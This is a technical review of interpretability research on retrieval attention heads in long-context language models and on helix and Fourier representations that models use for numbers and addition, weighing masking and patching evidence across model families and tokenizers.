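Suppose the hidden sentence, or needle, is "The spare key is under the blue flower pot outside", with one token per word. As the model writes "pot", a head gets credit if it attends most to "pot" in the needle, but not if it attends most to "flower". A head that gets credit for nine of the ten tokens scores 0.9. If it gets credit for only one of ten in the next test, its average falls to 0.5.

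Wu and colleagues used three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions in each text, for a total of 600 tests per model. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

Like Xu's score for name movers, the retrieval score depends only on attention. Induction heads and copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of the token they attend to, could therefore pass. The score needs to be combined with an ablation, which this literature usually calls masking.

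### Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5

About 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold in Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and 01.AI's Yi, while 45% to 73% scored zero.

Wu and colleagues then masked heads on a new set of needles. Masking the 50 best-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought the needle score below 50 in every model, while masking random heads lowered it far less. The masked models still wrote fluent text, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop. In one example, Llama 2 recommended going to the beach in San Francisco. Masking fewer heads often produced a partial answer that mentioned the sandwich but not the park.

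Masking retrieval heads also hurt Mistral-7B-Instruct's performance on reasoning tasks when the model reasoned step by step, but made little difference when it answered directly. This is what one would expect from heads that fetch text, because step-by-step reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps.

### Two correlations

Wu and colleagues also compared the scores head by head across models, matching heads by layer and number. The scores of a base model and its descendants had a correlation above 0.8. The descendants included a Llama 2 model trained further on long texts, the chat version of Qwen 1.5, and Mixtral, which Mistral AI presumably built from Mistral's weights.

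Retrieval heads correlate highly between a parent model and its descendants because a descendant starts with its parent's heads and later training changes them only slightly. Finding them in Qwen's chat model as well as its base model is therefore not a second replication. The study covers 11 models, but they come from only about six separate pretraining runs in four families.

The correlation between the retrieval-score maps of models from different families was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining recipes, but the arbitrary numbering of heads within a layer would be enough to produce it. Suppose two models each have one perfect retrieval head in every layer, placed at random among 32 heads, and every other head scores zero. The models have the same number of retrieval heads at the same depths, yet the expected correlation between their maps is zero. A low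 correlation is therefore not evidence for or against a shared mechanism. To compare the heads' positions, a researcher would first have to add up the scores within each layer.

### Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the search with a random five-character passphrase as the answer. Its simpler score is how often a head's strongest attention falls anywhere on the needle when the model is about to answer. With the same threshold of 0.1, it found retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B (4.1% of heads), Llama 3.1 8B (4.6%), Qwen2.5-7B (7.5%) and OLMo 2 7B (8.5%).

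Masking all 87 heads identified as retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The same contrast appeared in a second family, Qwen, so the causal role replicates. However, the heads identified depend on the score used. When Bayram switched to a stricter copying score, only 22% of the heads on either Qwen2.5 list were on both lists, compared with 47% for OLMo 2.

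Another experiment tested how the heads use rotary position encoding, which rotates some dimensions of the queries and keys quickly and others slowly. Zeroing the 32 slowest of each retrieval head's 128 dimensions cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. The slow dimensions rotate little over thousands of tokens, so they are well suited to matching a question with a distant sentence.

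The effect had the same direction in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral. This is one of the few replications of an internal detail of these heads. But all four families use rotary position encoding, so the agreement may come from the encoding rather than from anything the models learned independently.

### Training a model against a masked copy

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used retrieval heads to improve models. Their method, RetMask, gives the same instructions to a model and to a copy whose retrieval heads are masked, then trains the model to prefer its own answers over the copy's. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and two 7B versions of Olmo 3.

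They used Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 for Llama but 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3, because those settings gave better results in pilot experiments. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 heads therefore meet a looser definition of a retrieval head. These thresholds selected 40 heads in Llama and 79 in Qwen3.

The table gives average scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, with prompts of 128,000 tokens. The last two rows give scores for copies with the same number of other heads masked.

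| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Against a copy without retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Against a copy without random non-retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Against a copy without random heads of any kind | 47.04 | 45.86 |

RetMask raised Llama's score by 2.28 points and Qwen3's by 0.89. But masking non-retrieval heads also helped, so only about 1.5 points of Llama's gain and 0.1 of Qwen3's can come from the choice of heads. Random masking did slightly better than RetMask in Qwen3, but this result is uncertain because Ma and Okazaki report inconsistent scores for the same model. They give 45.86 in one place and 45.37 in their breakdown by task, where the seven task scores average 44.89. With one training run per setting, differences this small also mean little.

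At 64,000 tokens, the most Olmo 3 accepts, the ordinary version gained 0.59 points and the reasoning version 0.47. Ma and Okazaki had to correct a coding error in the Olmo experiments before they saw that the method worked in all the models.

### Families differ in how concentrated retrieval is

Ma and Okazaki attribute the uneven gains to how concentrated the retrieval scores are in each model. The average score over all heads was similar in Llama 3.1 (0.017) and Qwen3 (0.020), but Llama had more of the total in a few strong heads. Masking the strong heads produces clearly worse answers for the model to learn from if those heads do most of the copying, but the remaining heads can compensate if the copying is spread out.

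After training, the average score of Llama's masked heads rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for its other heads, so the training strengthened the heads it targeted. The link between concentration and gains is more tentative because it rests on four models, and the Olmo reasoning model's scores aren't comparable with the rest, since that model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Two papers give better evidence that Llama and Qwen differ in concentration. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded which heads were copying at each token. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) ran the needle test in five languages with a threshold of 0.01, a tenth of the original. Each row below compares the two families under a single rule.

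| Study | Heads counted | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram | Attend to the needle at least 10% of the time | 4.6% | 7.5% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Patel and colleagues | Score at least 0.01 in any of five languages | 17.9% | 25.9% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Lin and colleagues | Copy at least one token | 23.2% | 36.0% (Qwen3-8B) |

The absolute figures depend almost entirely on the rule used to detect retrieval heads, but Qwen has a larger share of them than Llama under every rule. Masking 50 heads therefore removes a larger fraction of Llama's retrieval heads, so a smaller performance drop in Qwen wouldn't show that its heads matter less. Bayram found that masking a fixed number of heads can hide a real effect, and instead masks the same fraction of each model's detected heads.

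A fixed list also misses heads that copy only occasionally. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lin and colleagues found about 13 heads copying at a typical token, and only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens were active at both. Masking the heads active at each token reduced performance much more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores.

Part of this result follows from the method. Lin and colleagues first let the model predict a token, then masked the heads that were attending to that token, so their choice of heads depended on the answer. Wu and colleagues had already found that weaker heads respond only to certain words, while 12 heads in a Llama 2 model were active in every test.

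### Heads that retrieve by meaning

Suppose a document says that a meeting takes place the day after Monday, and a model answers "Tuesday" when asked which day it is on. Some part of the model must have used that sentence, but "Tuesday" isn't in the text, so no head can be counted as copying it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, address this by scoring a head on how much attention it pays to the relevant text while the model reads the question:

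$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

where $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the relevant text, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from question token $t_q$ to text token $t_d$. The answer doesn't appear in the formula. To find the heads, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories.

In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the 32 best heads on this score were also among the 32 best on the copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads hurt performance much less. This is surprising because the copying heads were identified using that test. One possible reason is that a model has to locate the sentence before it can copy it, so if the earlier step fails, later copying heads have little relevant information to copy.

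The heads' positions fit this explanation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *DYSCO* that the query-focused heads in Qwen3-8B are in the middle layers (17 to 20 of 36). Patel and colleagues found 18 of the 50 strongest copying heads in the last three of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. However, the two models are from different generations of Qwen, and some of the late heads might be suppressing the token they attend to.

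The copying score seems to miss more in Qwen than in Llama. Zhang and colleagues used the attention of 16 heads to pick out the relevant parts of long chat histories. Heads chosen by the copying score found 81.5% of the relevant parts in Llama 3.1 8B and 70.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Query-focused heads, chosen with a new score and more realistic questions, found 85.6% and 83.2%. Most of the improvement in Qwen came from the new score, since heads chosen by applying it to the original needle test already found 79.7%.

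A model can also have working retrieval heads and still fail. Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of links between points and asked it to trace a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, single-step accuracy dropped from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% at most steps, but their attention to it fell sharply. Making all heads attend more to the text that the query-focused heads selected improved long-context performance in both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, without any training.

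### Other languages

Patel and colleagues tested English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. Of the heads that passed in at least one language, 57.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5-mini passed in all five. Much of the mechanism is therefore not specific to English. The heads that passed in only one language are harder to interpret, because with a threshold of 0.01 a head can pass or fail because of a handful of tokens.

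Patel and colleagues placed the needle in one language and asked for the answer in another. Some heads, which they call retrieval-transition heads, attended to the English word as the model wrote its German translation. In Qwen2.5-7B, at most six of the 15 strongest retrieval-transition heads in any language were also among the 15 strongest ordinary retrieval heads. Masking 25 retrieval-transition heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 54 points on average, compared with 22 for ordinary retrieval heads and 9 for random ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the drops were 17, 5 and 1 points.

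These heads probably do more than retrieve across languages. Masking them cut Llama's accuracy on English problems from 73% to 4%, although those problems involve no translation. In Qwen, masking them often made the output incoherent or repetitive, especially in German, so part of the drop reflects general damage to text generation.

### Models with few attention layers

Hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, and updates it at every token instead of storing keys and values for the whole text. If retrieval heads appeared only because standard models have so many spare heads, hybrids might have learned to retrieve another way.

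Hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers, also seem to rely on attention for retrieval, and a small share of their heads can be enough. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) removed all attention from two RecurrentGemma models and from Jamba, and each model's accuracy on the needle-in-a-haystack test fell to zero. Giving the models the context and question twice didn't help. Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with about 15% of its heads, though the paper selected the heads with the most focused attention instead of using a retrieval score. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) converted a 1B-parameter transformer into a hybrid and kept only ten attention heads, 2% of the total. The hybrid recovered over 95% of the original model's performance on tasks that depend on retrieval.

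Removing attention altogether could break a model. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B by combining the stored keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own small dictionary and its own instruction about which language to use. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language specified in the second.

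Attention layers do the lookup in these models, using a query that specifies what to look for. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers build this query. They gave Qwen3.5-9B two prompts with the same eight-entry dictionary but different questions, then copied the output of the three recurrent layers before attention layer 19 from the first prompt into the second. The model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. When they replaced the corresponding layers in IBM's Granite 4.0 with Qwen's, without changing either model's weights, Granite retrieved the right value 92% to 94% of the time. This is unusually direct evidence of a shared internal detail, because layers from one family worked inside a model from the other, but it comes from one artificial task.

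*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes retrieval as the work of coordinated heads, challenging Wu and colleagues' account of heads that each retrieve independently. A retrieval head in the original sense may therefore perform only the last step of a longer process. Needle-in-a-haystack scores can't settle this because they measure only whether a head attends to the right token at the end.

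The strict division between attention and recurrence also has exceptions. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied questions that take two lookups, such as where a ball is, given that it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In all twelve models, from nine families, a layer containing attention turned the intermediate answer ("Alice") into the final one ("garden"). In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, eight heads accounted for most of this effect, while in Granite it was spread over more heads.

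They then wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of the seven hybrids they tested this way, the change multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Recurrent layers can therefore retrieve a little by themselves, but an effect that small could easily go unnoticed in a needle test that counts only fully correct answers.

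## Helix representations of numbers and addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models use angles to calculate sums such as 17+25. A model can't copy the answer from the prompt as a retrieval head would, and it is unlikely to have memorised every sum separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

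The helix account holds that a model's activations for successive numbers lie along a helix, and that the model adds two numbers by rotating one by the angle of the other. The evidence for the helix is much stronger than the evidence for the rotation, because a model could store numbers on a helix and still add them another way.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined GPT-J's residual stream after layer 0 for the numbers 0 to 360, which GPT-J represents as single tokens. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into repeating waves, showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Part of the activation therefore repeats every ten numbers, and part alternates between odd and even. From 0 to 99, the activations also move along a nearly straight line as the number grows. The line breaks at 100, so GPT-J may represent three-digit numbers differently.

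The helix formula combines the line with the waves:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for the number $a$, the $T$s are the periods, and $C$ is a matrix of fitted weights. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, with one full turn every $T$ integers. A line and one circle would make an ordinary helix. The full version combines the line with four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, for a total of nine terms.

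Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 disappears if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360, but they kept that period because it mattered in later causal tests.

Fitting the formula in a given layer begins by reducing the activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict those dimensions from the nine terms, and a final step converts the result back to the full residual stream. In GPT-J, this approximates a vector of 4,096 entries using nine numbers.

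### Patching the helix back in

A formula can fit the activations closely even if the model doesn't use the structure it describes. The causal test runs the model on a sum such as "63+25=" and replaces the activation at "63" with the one the helix formula gives for "17". If the helix captures the information the model uses to add, the logit of "42", which is 17+25, should rise.

The table shows the rise in GPT-J at the best layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The result for the real activation shows roughly how large an effect to expect. The last three columns show alternatives to the helix, including one that keeps only the activation's first nine principal components.

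| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

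For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, more than any alternative. The circles do nearly as well without the line, so most of the useful information is periodic. The principal components do better than the helix on multiplication, division and the simple equation, which suggests that GPT-J's number activations contain some structure that the formula doesn't capture.

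Several controls support the result for addition. The helix still outperformed the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

The helix and the circles also outperform the alternatives at most settings in Pythia and Llama. Both the existence of the helix and its causal role therefore replicate. Llama is more informative than Pythia, because Pythia shares a developer and a training corpus with GPT-J.

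### Adding angles

On the circle with period 10, each step of one is 36 degrees. The number 17 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. These angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. The same calculation works on the other circles.

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 25 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even numbers |
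| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | 42 or 142 |

On the largest circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error could turn 42 into 43. On the circle with period 10, 42 and 43 are 36 degrees apart, but 42 and 52 are at the same point. A model that uses both circles can tolerate some error in each. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding numbers along the best straight line through GPT-J's activations. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

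GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. An error of 10 leaves the angles for periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers trained to do modular addition. Patching in GPT-J suggests the following steps:

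1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits, with help from a few late attention heads.

Patching 20 of the 448 heads has 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 carry the two numbers to the last token, and five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, write the sum to the output. The other four handle both the original numbers and the sum.

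The model can answer 80% of the prompts using about 1% of its MLP neurons, with the rest replaced by their averages. The inputs to these neurons vary periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, mostly at the four periods of the helix. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 respond mainly to $a$ and $b$, and those in later layers respond mainly to $a+b$.

### Is it really a rotation?

These experiments show that helices for $a$ and $b$ go into the middle MLP layers and a helix for $a+b$ comes out. They don't show what happens in between. A rotation would follow the standard identity

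$$\cos\theta_{a+b} = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b, \qquad \theta_n = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

and a similar one for the sine. The MLP layers would have to multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they do, but couldn't isolate this calculation.

At least one alternative exists, the Pizza algorithm, which other researchers found in one-layer transformers. It doubles the angle halfway between the two numbers. On the period-10 circle, 17 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180, so adding their vectors gives a vector halfway between them, at 216 degrees. Doubling 216 gives 432 degrees, or 72 again. Both algorithms start and end with the same angles, so we can't tell from the helices alone which one a model uses.

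Some pairs of numbers might distinguish a true rotation from a method that adds the two numbers' vectors and doubles the angle of the sum. For example, the vectors for 17 and 22 point in opposite directions on the period-10 circle, so they sum to zero and leave no angle to double. A true rotation would still work for this pair.

If a model stores numbers on a helix, its answer will probably lie on one too, however the model calculated it. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore go too far when they take the helix for $a+b$ at the last token as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

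| | GPT-J | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums | 80.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |
| Helix for the first number | strong causal effect | strong causal effect | strong causal effect |
| Helix for the sum at the last token | strong causal effect | strong causal effect | weaker causal effect |
| Heads and MLP layers traced in this study | yes | no | no |

Llama adds most accurately, but the account of the sum fits it least well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs may have led it to learn additional methods.

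### How Llama 3.1 8B builds a sum

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of their own and could in principle rotate August by six months.

The best evidence comes from patching between tasks. Copying the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt made the model output the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never made the model output a month. When Llama got a question about months wrong, it had often computed the right sum and failed only at converting it to a month.

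The MLP of layer 18 produces the sum, mostly through 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons has a characteristic period, and the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector pointing at the sum's angle.

A gated neuron multiplies two values, as a rotation requires. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a value from one input by a value from the other. This is more direct evidence for something like a rotation than Kantamneni and Tegmark had for GPT-J. On plain addition, however, both values in every neuron depend on both numbers, and the study doesn't show that the neurons' products match the angle-addition identity.

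Feucht and colleagues could reliably read the sum at periods 20 and 50 as well as 2, 5, 10 and 100. The original formula has no terms for periods 20 and 50, so it may miss part of Llama's representation, which may help explain its weaker fit there. Refitting the formula with these two periods added would be an easy check. They also had to amplify the waves tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably, which suggests that later layers use other information too.

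### Fast and slow waves

Before the helix paper, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic features in a GPT-2 XL model that they had fine-tuned on addition (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*). They removed either the low-frequency features, which give a number's approximate size, or the high-frequency ones, which determine its last digit. With neither removed, the model got 99.7% of sums right.

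| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute its last digit. This supports the periodic representation but conflicts with the results from GPT-J, where MLP layers seem to compute the entire sum.

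The difference could come from fine-tuning or from the method. The filter removes waves as they would appear in the logits. If an MLP layer calculates the last digit in other directions and a late attention head copies it to the output, the attention layer will appear to have calculated it. GPT-J has heads of roughly this kind.

The same study found similar periods in the outputs of GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which were not fine-tuned but were given four worked examples in the prompt. Of the models' errors, 93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2 were multiples of 10. These are further examples of periodic features in pretrained models, but the study applied the filter test only to the fine-tuned model.

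### One circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue that models store a number's digits separately, each on its own circle. They trained probes to read these circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, but accuracy was below 20% in most other bases.

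Representing each digit on its own circle is largely compatible with the helix. The circle for the units digit is the helix's circle with period 10. The two accounts differ on the tens digit. On the helix's circle with period 100, 39 is at 140.4 degrees, next to 40 at 144 degrees. On a circle for the tens digit, 39 would be at 108 degrees, the same as 31. Checking where a model places numbers like 39 would help decide between the two accounts.

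Levy and Geva also flipped one digit's circle in Llama, which should change that digit by 5. The output was exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected from a random replacement, and about half of the outputs were close. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but they clearly don't contain everything that determines it.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. For example, the answer to "347+231=" is 578. Copying in the units neurons' activations from "261+512=", whose answer is 773, should change 578 to 573. Such swaps on addition produced exactly the intended number in 33% to 69% of cases in Llama 3 8B, depending on the digit, in 44% to 54% in OLMo 2 7B, and in only 15% to 34% in Llama 3 70B.

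These groups are much less selective than the 28 neurons in layer 18. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a typical layer belong to one of them. The main experiments also excluded sums that need carrying, which would be hard to compute by handling each digit independently. But they cover three-digit numbers, for which the helix remains largely untested.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the units digit and the tens digit of a sum. Anthropic researchers had earlier found features of both kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

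### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules rather than using a single algorithm. This seems to be the most direct challenge to the Clock algorithm. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, promotes answers from 150 to 180 when a subtraction should give a result in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a particular digit pattern.

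In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the most important neurons could be assigned to at least one such rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy more on prompts the rule covers than on other prompts. The study reports similar results for Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, so it covers nearly the same models as the helix paper.

Most of these rules are easy to restate in terms of waves. A neuron that responds to even answers has period 2, and one that responds to a broad range of answers gives a rough estimate, as a slow wave does. The neurons in layer 18 also show that simple responses can combine into an orderly calculation. Much of the evidence therefore fits both accounts, which differ mainly on whether the neurons together carry out one algorithm.

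Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. Llama's addition neurons provide some support for this view, since they include activation patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't see in GPT-J.

The broader sequence of steps is similar across the models. In Llama 3 8B, as in GPT-J, a few attention heads carry each number to the last token, and MLP layers then produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues could first read the answer at the last token between 44% and 61% of the way up each model: layer 14 of 32 in Pythia, 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, 39 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

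### Newer models and other families

Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are weak evidence by themselves. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that nearly every model has them, including some whose embeddings don't separate numbers by their last digit. Probes that recover the exact number are more informative.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from sine and cosine waves. It identified numbers it hadn't seen in training with near-perfect accuracy from the embeddings of most Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little sign of a periodic pattern. That model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently add well without periodic embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may still form a helix in its first layers, since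 a helix fits GPT-J much better after layer 0 than before it.

A follow-up study, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), found the same kind of pattern throughout the layers of six models from those three families. It reports that the models agree perfectly on the 63 strongest frequencies, but the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The causal evidence is more useful. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, pushing its activations towards the wave pattern for the right one corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. This shows that later layers can use the pattern, but the experiment doesn't test how a model adds.

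Gemma and Qwen need a modified test because they split numbers into single digits. The helix formula assumes one activation for the whole number, but in "17" the activation at "1" can't depend on the "7" that follows it. Mistral 7B also splits numbers, and Levy and Geva could still read all the digits from the activation at the last digit, so that would be a sensible place to fit the helix. Baeumel and colleagues found digit-specific neurons in Gemma 2 9B, but they didn't fit a helix to its activations.

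*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) offers a behavioural clue about Qwen from multiplication errors. When Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A model that got the period-2 angle right and the period-5 angle wrong would make this kind of mistake. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models (68% and 70%) and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B.

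This difference between families may come from ability rather than mechanism. The Llama and Gemma models got 25% and 29% of the products right, compared with 50% to 61% for the Qwen models. Bolton and colleagues looked only at answers, so their results don't show whether Qwen stores numbers on a helix. To test this, one could fit the helix at the last digit of each number in Qwen and patch it into addition prompts, then check the MLP layers that build the sum for the products that a rotation requires.

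## What tokenizers and word statistics contribute to shared number representations

Periodic number representations are widespread in language models, but they may come from the training text or the tokenizer rather than from a solution each model learns independently. All these models learn from text in which people write numbers in base 10, and each model's tokenizer determines which strings of digits count as one symbol. Either could produce a period of 10 in a model that has never learned to add.

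### How different families split 1234

Older tokenizers treat digits much like letters. They use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. Whether a number gets its own token depends on how common it was in the text used to train the tokenizer. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show that GPT-3's tokenizer, which is nearly identical to GPT-2's, handles numbers inconsistently. The number 710 can have a token when 711 doesn't, and four-digit numbers split in several different ways. Most newer tokenizers split numbers by a fixed rule instead.

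| Family | Numbers with their own token | 1234 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 of those from 0 to 999 | no fixed rule: 12 · 34, 123 · 4 or another split |
| Pythia | all from 0 to 557, and some above | no fixed rule |
| Llama 2 | 0 to 9 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 |
| Llama 3 | 0 to 999 | 123 · 4 |
| Gemma 2 | 0 to 9 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | 0 to 9 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 |

*IGC* (2025) tested the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left, so the last digit of a four-digit number is left on its own. Zhou and colleagues give 520 as the highest number with its own token in GPT-2 XL, which seems inconsistent with the 819 numbers below 1,000 that have one. The unbroken run of single-token numbers probably ends at 520.

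Models in the same family don't always tokenize numbers the same way. Llama 3 uses a different rule from Llama 2. The first OLMo used plain byte pair encoding, while OLMo 2 has a token for every number up to 999. Phi-3.5 splits numbers into digits, but Phi 4 doesn't.

### Why a change of tokenizer is a useful test

In Llama 3, the number 17 has its own embedding, one of 1,000 vectors that training can arrange in any pattern. Qwen has ten digit embeddings, so it has no vector for 17 until some layer combines the "1" with the "7". If ten models that tokenize numbers as Llama 3 does share a pattern, the tokenization may produce it, and the tenth model adds little evidence beyond the first. A pattern that appears in both Llama 3 and Qwen can't depend on either tokenization scheme, although it could still come from the text that both models were trained on.

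Few studies make this comparison, because experiments are easier when each number is a single token. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) covers only Llama models, three of them, for this reason. *All for One* (2025) leaves Qwen and Gemma to future work. The number embeddings that Štefánik and colleagues compared across OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 also come from a single tokenization scheme. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they make the literature look more varied than it is.

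Levy and Geva compared models that tokenize numbers differently. Their digit probes worked about equally well in Llama 3 8B and in Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. The Llama result is more informative because Llama's tokenizer does not indicate that 17 and 27 share a 7. They also report that the probes extend to numbers written out as words, which neither digit scheme covers. But they ran their causal test only on Llama.

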